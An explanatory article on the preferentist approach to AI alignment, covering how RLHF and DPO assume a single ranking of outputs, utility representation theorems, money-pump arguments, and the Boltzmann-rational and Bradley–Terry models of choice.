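# Preferentist AI alignment and the assumption that outputs have a single underlying ranking

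## What the preferentist approach claims

AI alignment is the technical project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Values are hard to state precisely enough for a machine, so researchers have mostly worked with preferences, which seem easier to work with. A preference is what a person would rather have when there is a choice. The preferentist approach is the family of views on which preferences represent human values and an AI system is aligned when it acts to satisfy those preferences. Its tools come from economics and decision theory, and its best-known application is training chat assistants on people's judgments of the assistants' answers.

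### One prompt and three answers

A woman writes to an assistant: "My father is 81 and his doctor says he has early dementia. Should he still be driving?" Here are three possible replies. Answer A is the most accurate. It explains how doctors assess fitness to drive and what the family may have to report, at moderate length and in the tone of a leaflet. Answer B is the warmest and longest. It has several paragraphs on how hard the conversation with her father will be, and it includes most of the facts. Answer C is the shortest and leaves out the most. It has three fairly kind sentences and ends with the advice to ask the doctor.

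Each answer is an output, which is anything a system may produce and a person may judge. A preference is an ordering of two outputs, such as A being better than B for this woman. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the word has several meanings. It can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a greater liking for one, or a judgment that one is better all things considered. These can conflict. Late at night the woman might pick C because it is short, like B best, and tell a friend the next day that A was the answer she needed.

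A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Representation theorems give the conditions under which such numbers exist. Reward comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number and adjusts its behavior to get more. The reward of output y for prompt x is usually written r(x,y). For a chat assistant, the number typically comes from a reward model, a trained network whose score for each output is meant to represent how much people prefer it. Preferentist methods assume that utility, which describes a person's preferences, is the same quantity as reward, which is used to train a machine.

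### Four theses and a borrowed name

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define the approach by four theses. The descriptive thesis, which comes from rational choice theory, is that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. If that is right, the woman's choice among the three answers shows, with some error, which one she ranks highest.

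According to the normative thesis, a rational person or machine chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be upset or to just want the facts. If answer A has a utility of 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, its expected utility is 6. If answer B has utilities of 7 and 3, its expected utility is 5. A rational assistant therefore gives answer A. Under this thesis, engineers should design and analyse AI systems as agents that decide in this way.

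The remaining theses concern alignment. A system is aligned with a single principal, the person it acts for, when it acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. With several principals, it should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. If the woman prefers B and her brother, who wants only the facts, prefers A, the system needs a rule for combining their preferences before it has anything to maximise.

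Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a cluster of views, not a unified theory, and observe that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of the theses. The theses can be held separately. An engineer who fits a reward to people's choices relies on the descriptive thesis and on preference matching, but may never have asked whether rational agents must maximise expected utility. A theorist can accept expected utility as the standard for machines while doubting that people come close to meeting it. The name "preferentist" is a critics' term, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the theses in order to challenge them.

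They borrowed the word from the philosophy of welfare, and credit Baber's (2011) encyclopedia entry *Preference-Satisfaction*, which uses preferentism as another name for the desire theory. This is a subjectivist account of well-being that competes with hedonism (only pleasure is good in itself) and with objective-list theories (some things are good whatever anyone's attitude to them). Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, had already used the word for a theory of what it is for someone's life to go well. In a later article, *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber argued that it is a mistake to equate preferentism with the desire theory, and that preferentism is an account of betterness, on which someone who prefers x to y is better off getting x. The AI version is closer to this comparative one, because an annotator who reads A and B for a training set reports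 only which is better, not how good either is.

Philosophers use preferentism to explain what makes a life go well, but AI researchers have borrowed it to answer a different question, which is what a machine should aim at. Someone could believe that a good life means getting what one wants and still think that an assistant should follow the rules of its job.

### How training methods embody the theses

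Inverse reinforcement learning turns the descriptive thesis into an algorithm. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built on this with a formal definition of value alignment as pure preference matching. In its definition, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

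Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns people's preferences by asking them to compare outputs rather than by watching their behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which a person compared two short clips of an agent's behaviour and indicated the better one. The method fits a reward model to many such comparisons, then trains the agent to score highly on it. With a language model, the person compares answers instead of clips. The paper describes a reward function that "generates" the human's preferences, so the numerical rewards come first and the person's comparisons are their visible effects. An economist would instead start with the ranking and treat the numbers as a summary of it.

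Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a mapping between language models and reward functions that lets a developer do this with an ordinary classification loss. The reward is implicit in the probabilities that the language model gives to its own answers, so DPO still assumes that people's choices reflect a single underlying score.

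Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, find the same structure well outside language models, in kidney exchanges, school-choice mechanisms and recommender systems that maximise engagement. What these have in common, as they describe it, is that each individual usually comes with a complete ordering of all possible outcomes that does not depend on context. For a chat assistant, the approach comes down to a chain of five assumptions:

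1. A ranking exists. The woman's preferences put A, B, C and every other possible answer in one order from worse to better, perhaps with ties.
2. Numbers represent it. Some utility function gives higher numbers to the answers she prefers.
3. Her choices are noisy readings of those numbers. She usually picks the better answer, and errs more often when two answers are close (the Boltzmann-rational model gives the formula).
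4. A reward can be fitted. From enough comparisons, a developer can recover a function r(x,y) that also scores answers nobody has compared.
5. Optimising the reward serves people. A model that scores higher on r gives answers that are better for those who use it.

None of the later steps checks the earlier ones. A reward model scores both A and B whether or not the woman has a settled ranking of them.

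### Evidence of value, or the goal itself

Much preferentist work treats two claims as one. The evidence claim is that people's preferences are good evidence of what they value, and the goal claim is that alignment consists in satisfying those preferences. Li (2026), in the research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes how easily people move from the first claim to the second. According to the brief, developers of most widely deployed systems assume, explicitly or implicitly, that a system that behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values.

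Economists made the same shift in the twentieth century, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016). In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable, so he used desires and aversions, expressed in money, as an indirect gauge. Later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and held that well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

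Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, argues that welfare economics needs no theory of welfare, because preferences can serve as evidence of well-being. Sarch (2015), in a critical note on Hausman and McPherson, replied that this evidence still has to be shown to be reliable. His point applies to AI with little change. The claim that preferences are evidence of welfare is weaker than the claim that welfare is preference satisfaction, but it is empirical, and a developer who relies on it should explain when people's choices track what they value.

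The two claims differ in practice when a preference rests on a mistake. Suppose the woman picks C over A without knowing that C leaves out something her family is required to report. Under the evidence claim, her pick is one piece of information, which a developer may weigh against others, such as a doctor's reading of the same answers. Under the goal claim in its plainest form, C was the aligned answer. A defender can appeal instead to what she would have preferred had she known the facts, but that is a different target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists revealed preferences and informed preferences as separate candidates for what an AI system should be aligned with, along with instructions, intentions, interests and values.

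Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of the evidence claim and reject the goal claim. In their view, people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can serve as a proxy for them, but should not themselves be the target. The stage of RLHF where people compare answers is compatible with either claim. But training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so the score works as the goal even if the developer regards the comparisons only as evidence.

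### How common the approach is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentism the dominant practice of AI alignment. The best available count is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which takes Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique as one of its starting points. Smart and colleagues chose four influential "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations: the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, two Anthropic papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. They found 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds, sorted them by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

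Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Most questions had two options plus "not applicable". The annotators discussed many of their disagreements but did not settle all of them. The table gives the main results with two measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

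| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement on the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Describes values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
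| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Only 9% of the papers treated principles, rather than preferences, as the basis of values. Smart and colleagues report overall annotator agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their reliability table average about 70%. The figures on preferences and on utility maximisation are among the more reliable. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every paper falls into one category, so raw agreement deserves some weight in such cases. The last two rows are of little use because the annotators agreed on them about half the time.

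The sampling is a bigger problem than the coding. All four seeds are about training models on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to be too. The 82% figure therefore describes the literature that grew out of RLHF, not alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues don't claim that their review is complete, and they concede that the 87% is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is an inherent part of RLHF. Researchers can also use a method without holding the theory behind it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, agree that technical proposals often presuppose human preferences as the target, but think that some of the agreement is merely verbal, because "human preferences" is a flexible expression that authors tend to leave at an intuitive level. The review does support the narrower conclusion that, in the most cited work on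 value alignment up to 2024, preferences were the default stand-in for values and few authors said what values are.

Practice has changed somewhat since the earliest of those papers. Edelman and colleagues describe a shift towards values written out as text, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its models and OpenAI's Model Spec. But written values do not always replace comparisons. In many of the papers that Smart and colleagues read, a language model generates two responses to a prompt, and human raters, other language models or both decide which better fits the researchers' chosen criteria. When a language model judges, the training data are pairs of answers with one marked as better, and a developer who fits a single score to them still assumes that one ranking lies behind the verdicts.

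## From a ranking of outputs to a utility function

The preferentist approach starts with a ranking of outputs and then replaces the ranking with numbers. Whether numbers can represent a person's preferences depends mainly on whether those preferences are complete and transitive.

Write y ≿ z when a person finds output y at least as good as output z. She strictly prefers y to z, written y ≻ z, when y ≿ z holds and z ≿ y does not. She is indifferent between them, written y ∼ z, when both hold. The two properties are then:

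- **Completeness:** for any outputs y and z, either y ≿ z or z ≿ y, or both.
- **Transitivity:** for any outputs y, z and w, if y ≿ z and z ≿ w, then y ≿ w.

Complete and transitive preferences put all outputs in a single ranking from worse to better, allowing ties. The preferentist approach does not need a strict linear order, in which one of any two different outputs is always better. Most readers would consider two versions of answer A that differ only by a comma equally good, and a reward model can give both the same score.

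### Turning the ranking into numbers

When the set of outputs is finite, each output's utility u can be the number of outputs that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If the woman who asked about her father's driving ranks A above B and B above C, then A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1. If she is indifferent between A and B, both score 3 and C scores 1.

To see that the recipe always works, suppose that y ≿ z. By transitivity, y is at least as good as everything that z is at least as good as, so y's count cannot be lower than z's. If she strictly prefers y to z, y's count also includes y itself, which z's does not, so y scores strictly higher. By completeness, every pair falls under either y ≿ z or z ≻ y. So y ≿ z exactly when u(y) ≥ u(z), which means that the numbers represent the ranking.

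Numerical scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Scores also cannot represent a pair of outputs that the person is unable to compare, because given any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many answers, so the counting recipe covers them. On an infinite set, complete and transitive preferences can have no utility function. For example, a person might rank answers by accuracy and use warmth only to break ties, with both qualities varying continuously from 0 to 1. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval of scores, running from the coldest answer at that level to the warmest, and the intervals could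 not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of accuracy than fractions. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that a continuity condition removes the problem. The condition requires that if y is better than z, then outputs close enough to y are also better than z, and y is better than outputs close enough to z. With completeness and transitivity, this guarantees a continuous utility function on ordinary spaces such as the one in the example. The person who puts accuracy first violates the condition, because for her the smallest loss of accuracy outweighs any gain in warmth.

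Scores obtained this way are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, so 100, 2, 1 would serve as well as 3, 2, 1. A developer cannot tell from the ranking whether A is slightly or vastly better than B.

### Why training needs the size of the gaps

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and training aims to raise the expected reward under those probabilities. Suppose a developer has to choose between a model that always gives the woman answer B and a model that gives her A half the time and C half the time. The table gives each model's expected reward under three sets of scores, all of which rank A above B and B above C.

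| Scores for A, B and C | Always B | A or C with equal chance | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 100, 2, 1 | 2 | 50.5 | A or C |
| 100, 99, 1 | 99 | 50.5 | Always B |

The gaps would not matter if the developer could train a model that always gives A, since A ranks first under all three. But developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and the same network has to answer every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse.

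John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s what a person's preferences must be like for such gaps to mean something. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For lotteries X, Y and Z there are four axioms:

- **Completeness** and **transitivity**, as above, but applied to lotteries.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is better than one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, for any p above 0 and up to 1.
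- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

A person satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as preferring lotteries with higher expected utility. That function is cardinal, meaning that it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The ratio of two gaps in utility is therefore a fact about her preferences. The scores 3, 2, 1 and 5, 3, 1 represent the same preferences because the two gaps are equal in each set, but 100, 2, 1 represents different preferences.

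The theorem also suggests a way to measure the gaps. If C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1, then the utility of B is the probability p at which the woman is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If she would give up B only for at least a 90% chance of A, B has a utility of 0.9. Annotators in RLHF normally compare single answers rather than lotteries, so their comparisons do not contain this information.

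The additional axioms are also open to dispute. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a book-length defence of all four axioms, describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Mixing each option in the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing gives the second pair, so this person violates independence, although many people find the pattern reasonable. A developer who would not accept any chance, however small, of lethal medical advice in return for better prose violates continuity, because no finite gap between the scores can express that preference.

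### What comparisons within a prompt leave open

In preference datasets, annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm can reliably find the best model from such comparisons alone. They start from one person's preferences over whole models, which they take to be the developer's, so disagreement between people plays no part. They assume these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which implies that a model's value is a sum over prompts of its expected reward on each, for some reward function r(x,y).

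The proof needs only two models that give the same answers to every prompt except two. Model 1 answers prompt 1 better, and model 2 answers prompt 2 better. Two possible developers might agree on which answer is better for every prompt but give the prompts different weight. If prompt 1 is the question about dementia and driving and prompt 2 asks for a birthday poem, one developer might value the improvements on them at 100 and 1, and so prefer model 1. The other might value them at 1 and 5, and prefer model 2. Both would label every pair of answers the same way, so their datasets would be identical. Any algorithm given that dataset would return the same model for both developers, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

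The impossibility result applies to the worst case. If one model is at least as good as the alternatives on every prompt and better on some, comparisons are enough to identify it. But trade-offs between prompts seem to be common. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

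The proof assumes the labels contain no errors. Developers usually derive a cardinal scale from errors, because under the Boltzmann-rational model a more lopsided split of choices implies a larger gap in utility. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone will reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will reject one with dangerous medical advice, so the two gaps would look equally large. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate how often people prefer one to the other.

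They propose asking annotators the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The developer then fits r so that the difference in reward between the two answers is as close as possible to that amount. With enough data, and if each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator, this identifies the best model. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, using hypothetical payments, from five annotators, who reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

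In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the figures were 92% and 33%. This is fairly good evidence that stated amounts contain information that plain comparisons lack. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promise, which may have inflated the result.

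They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the full dataset. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When the pairs were weighted by the stated amounts, the new method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs where the difference was stylistic. This pattern would be expected under the theory if the amounts shift effort towards the differences that annotators care about most.

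Annotators could also show how much they prefer one answer to another without using money, by comparing lotteries over answers, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. Whitfill and Slocum list this as future work. The limitation therefore comes from what annotators compare as much as from how they answer. But all of these methods require complete and transitive preferences.

### The money-pump argument for transitivity

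Why think that anyone's preferences are transitive? The best-known argument is that intransitive preferences would let someone else take a person's money for nothing. Suppose the woman prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because C leaves too much out, and C to A because A reads like a leaflet. She holds answer A, and a company offers her a series of trades:

1. It offers C in exchange for A. She prefers C, so she accepts.
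2. It offers B in exchange for C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
3. It offers A in exchange for B and ten cents. She prefers A to B by some margin, so if ten cents is within that margin she accepts.

She is back where she started, but ten cents poorer, and the company can begin again.

But she can avoid the loss if she knows the whole series of trades in advance. She can foresee that once she holds B, she will pay ten cents to get A back. Accepting B therefore means ending up with A minus ten cents, and she prefers C to that. So she takes C in the first trade, refuses B in the second and pays nothing.

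Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers that works against people who look ahead. The woman again holds A. The company first offers to go away for ten cents. If she refuses, it offers to swap A for B and stop there. If she refuses that, it offers to swap A for C. She reasons backwards from the end. She would accept C at the last offer, so at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A minus ten cents. She prefers A minus ten cents, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

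She might reply that she can resolve to refuse every offer and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then keep A at the last offer despite preferring C, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. The reply seems stronger to anyone who thinks a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out. If the reply succeeds, cyclic preferences are no longer exploitable, but they still cannot be represented by a utility function.

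She might also deny that there is a cycle, because A when the alternative is B is a different option from A when the alternative is C. Gustafsson accepts that options should be distinguished where a rational person could care about the difference. Without some limit of this kind, one could make any pattern of choices consistent by describing the options more finely. In AI, a reward r(x,y) depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a developer who distinguishes answers by what the annotator saw next to them can no longer use a single score for A.

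Ties raise a separate difficulty. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference and so falls short of defending transitivity in full. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and still prefer three lumps to one. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, and her preferences are intransitive without forming a strict cycle. Gustafsson deals with such cases by combining the options into gambles. Let A, B and C be the cups with one, two and three lumps, and let three events be possible, exactly one of which will happen:

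| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gamble 1 is as good as gamble 2 in events 1 and 2 and better in event 3, so she should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a strict cycle, which the company can exploit. This step assumes that she should prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in one, which few people would deny.

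Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about what rationality requires. Gustafsson says he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm in practice. A developer who fits a reward to comparisons needs to know whether annotators actually have transitive preferences, and only experiments on their choices can settle that.

### Why it does not establish completeness

An annotator who has to click on one of two answers may do so without finding it better and without finding the two equally good, so her click does not show that her preferences are complete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the owner were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, there is a gap in her preferences, and completeness fails. Completeness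 does not require her to have already ranked every possible answer. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. On this view, there is a gap only if the comparison would produce no ranking.

Suppose there is such a gap between A and B, and ten cents is too little to close it. The company offers to swap A for B, and then B for A minus ten cents. The woman's preferences permit both trades but require neither. She may end up paying for what she already had, but she can also keep A, or take B and stop. Someone with a strict cycle has to act against a preference to stop losing money.

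Gustafsson therefore adds a principle of caution: do not go down a path that might end in something worse than a sure option now available, if it cannot end in anything better. With it he constructs a series of four offers. The woman holds A, and at each step she can accept and stop or refuse and go on:

1. Keep A for ten cents.
2. Keep A for twenty cents.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay ten cents.

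At the last offer she might choose either option, so continuing past offer 3 could leave her with B minus ten cents and cannot get her anything she prefers to B. Being cautious, she therefore takes B at offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she is choosing between B and A minus twenty cents, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with A minus twenty cents and cannot get her anything she prefers to A minus ten cents, so she accepts offer 1 and pays the ten cents.

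Thornley replies that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she has refused to pay ten cents to keep A, she will not later pay twenty. The policy protects her from every money pump for completeness, and as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can look ahead, it never makes her act against a preference. Their main disagreement is over Gustafsson's principle that options she can no longer have are irrelevant to what she should choose now. The principle is plausible when a person has a definite preference between the remaining options, but when she has none, it is hard to see why she should not let her earlier choices decide, and Thornley seems to have the stronger argument.

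Thornley directs the objection at the claim that advanced AI agents must come to maximise expected utility or else be exploitable, but it applies to people too. It also affects the case for transitivity, because Gustafsson's full argument for transitivity assumes completeness, although his argument against strict cycles does not.

A person's strict preferences could therefore contain no cycles and still leave gaps in her ranking. For a finite set of answers, scores can be assigned that agree with all of her strict preferences, but they also compare pairs that she does not rank. If she prefers both A and B to C but does not rank A against B, scoring A, B and C as 3, 2, 1 fits her preferences as well as scoring them 2, 3, 1. A reward model will still score one of A and B higher or give them the same score, and training will use that result as if it were her preference.

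## The Boltzmann-rational model of choice

A ranking determines which answer a person would pick if she never made mistakes, but a reader who prefers A to B may sometimes click on B. Preferentist methods therefore need a rule that connects a person's utilities to her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify Boltzmann rationality as the most common such rule in machine learning and alignment. It is named after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same mathematical form. Under this rule, a person is more likely to choose a better option but is never certain to choose it.

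### The formula

When a person chooses from a set of options, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′)),

where U(c) is the utility of c and the sum covers every option c′ in the set. More briefly, P(c) is proportional to exp(βU(c)). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice.

Suppose answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the woman who asked about her father's driving, and β is 1. The weights are then about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives her a 66.5% chance of picking A, 24.5% of picking B and 9.0% of picking C.

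With only A and B on offer, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to β times the difference in utility. Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how the probabilities change with β.

| β | A over B (gap of 1) | A over C (gap of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% |
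| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity her probability of picking the better answer approaches 1. The figure of 73.1% appears twice because a gap of 2 at β = 0.5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1.

Noisy choices can form a cycle even when the underlying utilities give a consistent ranking. If the woman compares each of the three pairs once at β = 1, her answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time. A single observed cycle is therefore weak evidence against an underlying ranking.

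### Noise added to utility

The oldest derivation comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person perceives the strength of each option with some error and picks whichever seems stronger. Models of this type are now called random utility models. In them, a person adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace later developments in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

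Thurstone assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) errors. The Boltzmann formula results if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. An option's weight is w = exp(βU). If the spread of the Gumbel errors is proportional to 1/β, the probability that A's total falls below some value x is exp(−w(A)exp(−βx)), and likewise for B. The probability that A wins is the chance that A's total is close to x while B's is below x, added up over all x. This equals w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. The same calculation works for any number of options.

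Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument about when errors would be Gumbel rather than Gaussian. It treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The sensation is approximately Gaussian if it is the average of those stimuli, and approximately Gumbel, for many common kinds of stimulus, if it is the largest of them. Neither assumption obviously describes what happens when someone reads two answers about dementia.

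The two distributions usually fit the data about equally well. If both models give A a 73.1% chance of beating B, the Gaussian model gives A an 89.1% chance of beating C, and the logistic model gives 88.1%. The predictions diverge when choices are nearly unanimous. At a gap of 5, the logistic model predicts an error in about one choice in 150, and the Gaussian model in about one in 1,000. The estimated size of a very large gap therefore depends on an assumption about noise that is hard to test with ordinary datasets.

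The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a reader compares answer A with a copy that contains one spelling mistake. If she overrates A's leaflet-like tone, she overrates it in the copy too, so the errors cancel and she almost always picks the version without the mistake. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the errors are independent, so under it her consistent choices imply a large gap in utility. This is one way to explain Whitfill and Slocum's objection that a spelling mistake can look as serious as dangerous medical advice.

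Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present random utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. These models are more general, since they allow Gaussian or correlated errors, but they include the Boltzmann model as the case with independent Gumbel errors.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each option has a positive strength and beats another with probability equal to its share of their combined strength. They had rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo published in the 1920s to rate chess players. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule, for any number of options, from a single axiom.

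Under Luce's choice axiom, when some options are removed, the probability of picking a remaining option must equal its probability in the full set divided by the total probability of the options that remain. In the example, the woman picks A 66.5% of the time and B 24.5% of the time when all three answers are available. If C is removed, the axiom requires her to pick A with probability 66.5/(66.5 + 24.5), or 73.1%. The ratio of A choices to B choices is the same with or without C, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

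Let each option's strength be its probability of being picked from the full set. By the axiom, its probability of being picked from any smaller set is its strength divided by the total strength of that set. Any positive number can be written as exp(βU), so we can write each strength this way, with U as the option's utility, which gives the Boltzmann formula.

That last step is harmless if utility means whatever number makes the formula work. But if utility has its own meaning, the exponential is a further assumption, which Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) add explicitly in *LESS is More* when they move from Luce's rule to the Boltzmann model. If the woman's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B. She might still confuse A with B as often as she confuses B with C, and the Boltzmann model would then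 make the two gaps equal. Luce's axiom doesn't guarantee that error rates and attitudes to risk produce the same scale.

### Maximum entropy and the cost of deliberating

The derivation from entropy in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts with a person who satisfices, meaning that she settles for an option that is good enough. The paper represents this by supposing an observer knows that her expected reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount, ε. Many probability distributions have that shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out one, because it adds the least information. That distribution is the Boltzmann model, and ε determines β.

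With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the woman's expected utility is about 1.58, so the shortfall ε is about 0.42. If she chose at random, her expected utility would be 1 and ε would be 1. A larger ε means a lower β.

A modeller who knows only the average shortfall can use this to decide what to assume. But it does not show that people choose this way, and Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce himself doubted whether maximum entropy applied to choice.

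The same mathematics can be read as a claim about people. Suppose that a person starts out choosing at random and has to make an effort to do better. She picks her probabilities to maximise

expected utility + (1/β) × entropy,

where entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. The second term represents the effort she saves by leaving her choice partly to chance, and the solution is again the Boltzmann formula. Here 1/β is the price of deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work of this kind, in which agents spend energy investigating which option is best. If it is right, β is not a fixed trait of a person, because a tired annotator, or one paid by the item, would have a lower β than the same annotator after a rest.

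Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the Bradley–Terry model, including some from sudden-death play-offs and the playground game of conkers. They remark that several of the axiomatic derivations are close to restatements of one idea. The number of derivations is therefore better evidence of the formula's mathematical convenience than of how annotators choose.

### How the model reached AI

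Economists adopted the formula to study choices such as how to travel to work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces a line from Daniel McFadden's logit model of the 1970s, through models of choices made over time, to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and then to direct preference optimisation.

Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so it did not need the formula. Each demonstration gave a set of inequalities in which the path taken had at least as much reward as every other path. Jeon and colleagues describe this as the case in which β goes to infinity. A version from 2007 used the Boltzmann distribution instead, so that a person's mistake made some reward functions less probable without ruling them out. Christiano and colleagues later used the two-option case of the distribution to fit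 their reward model.

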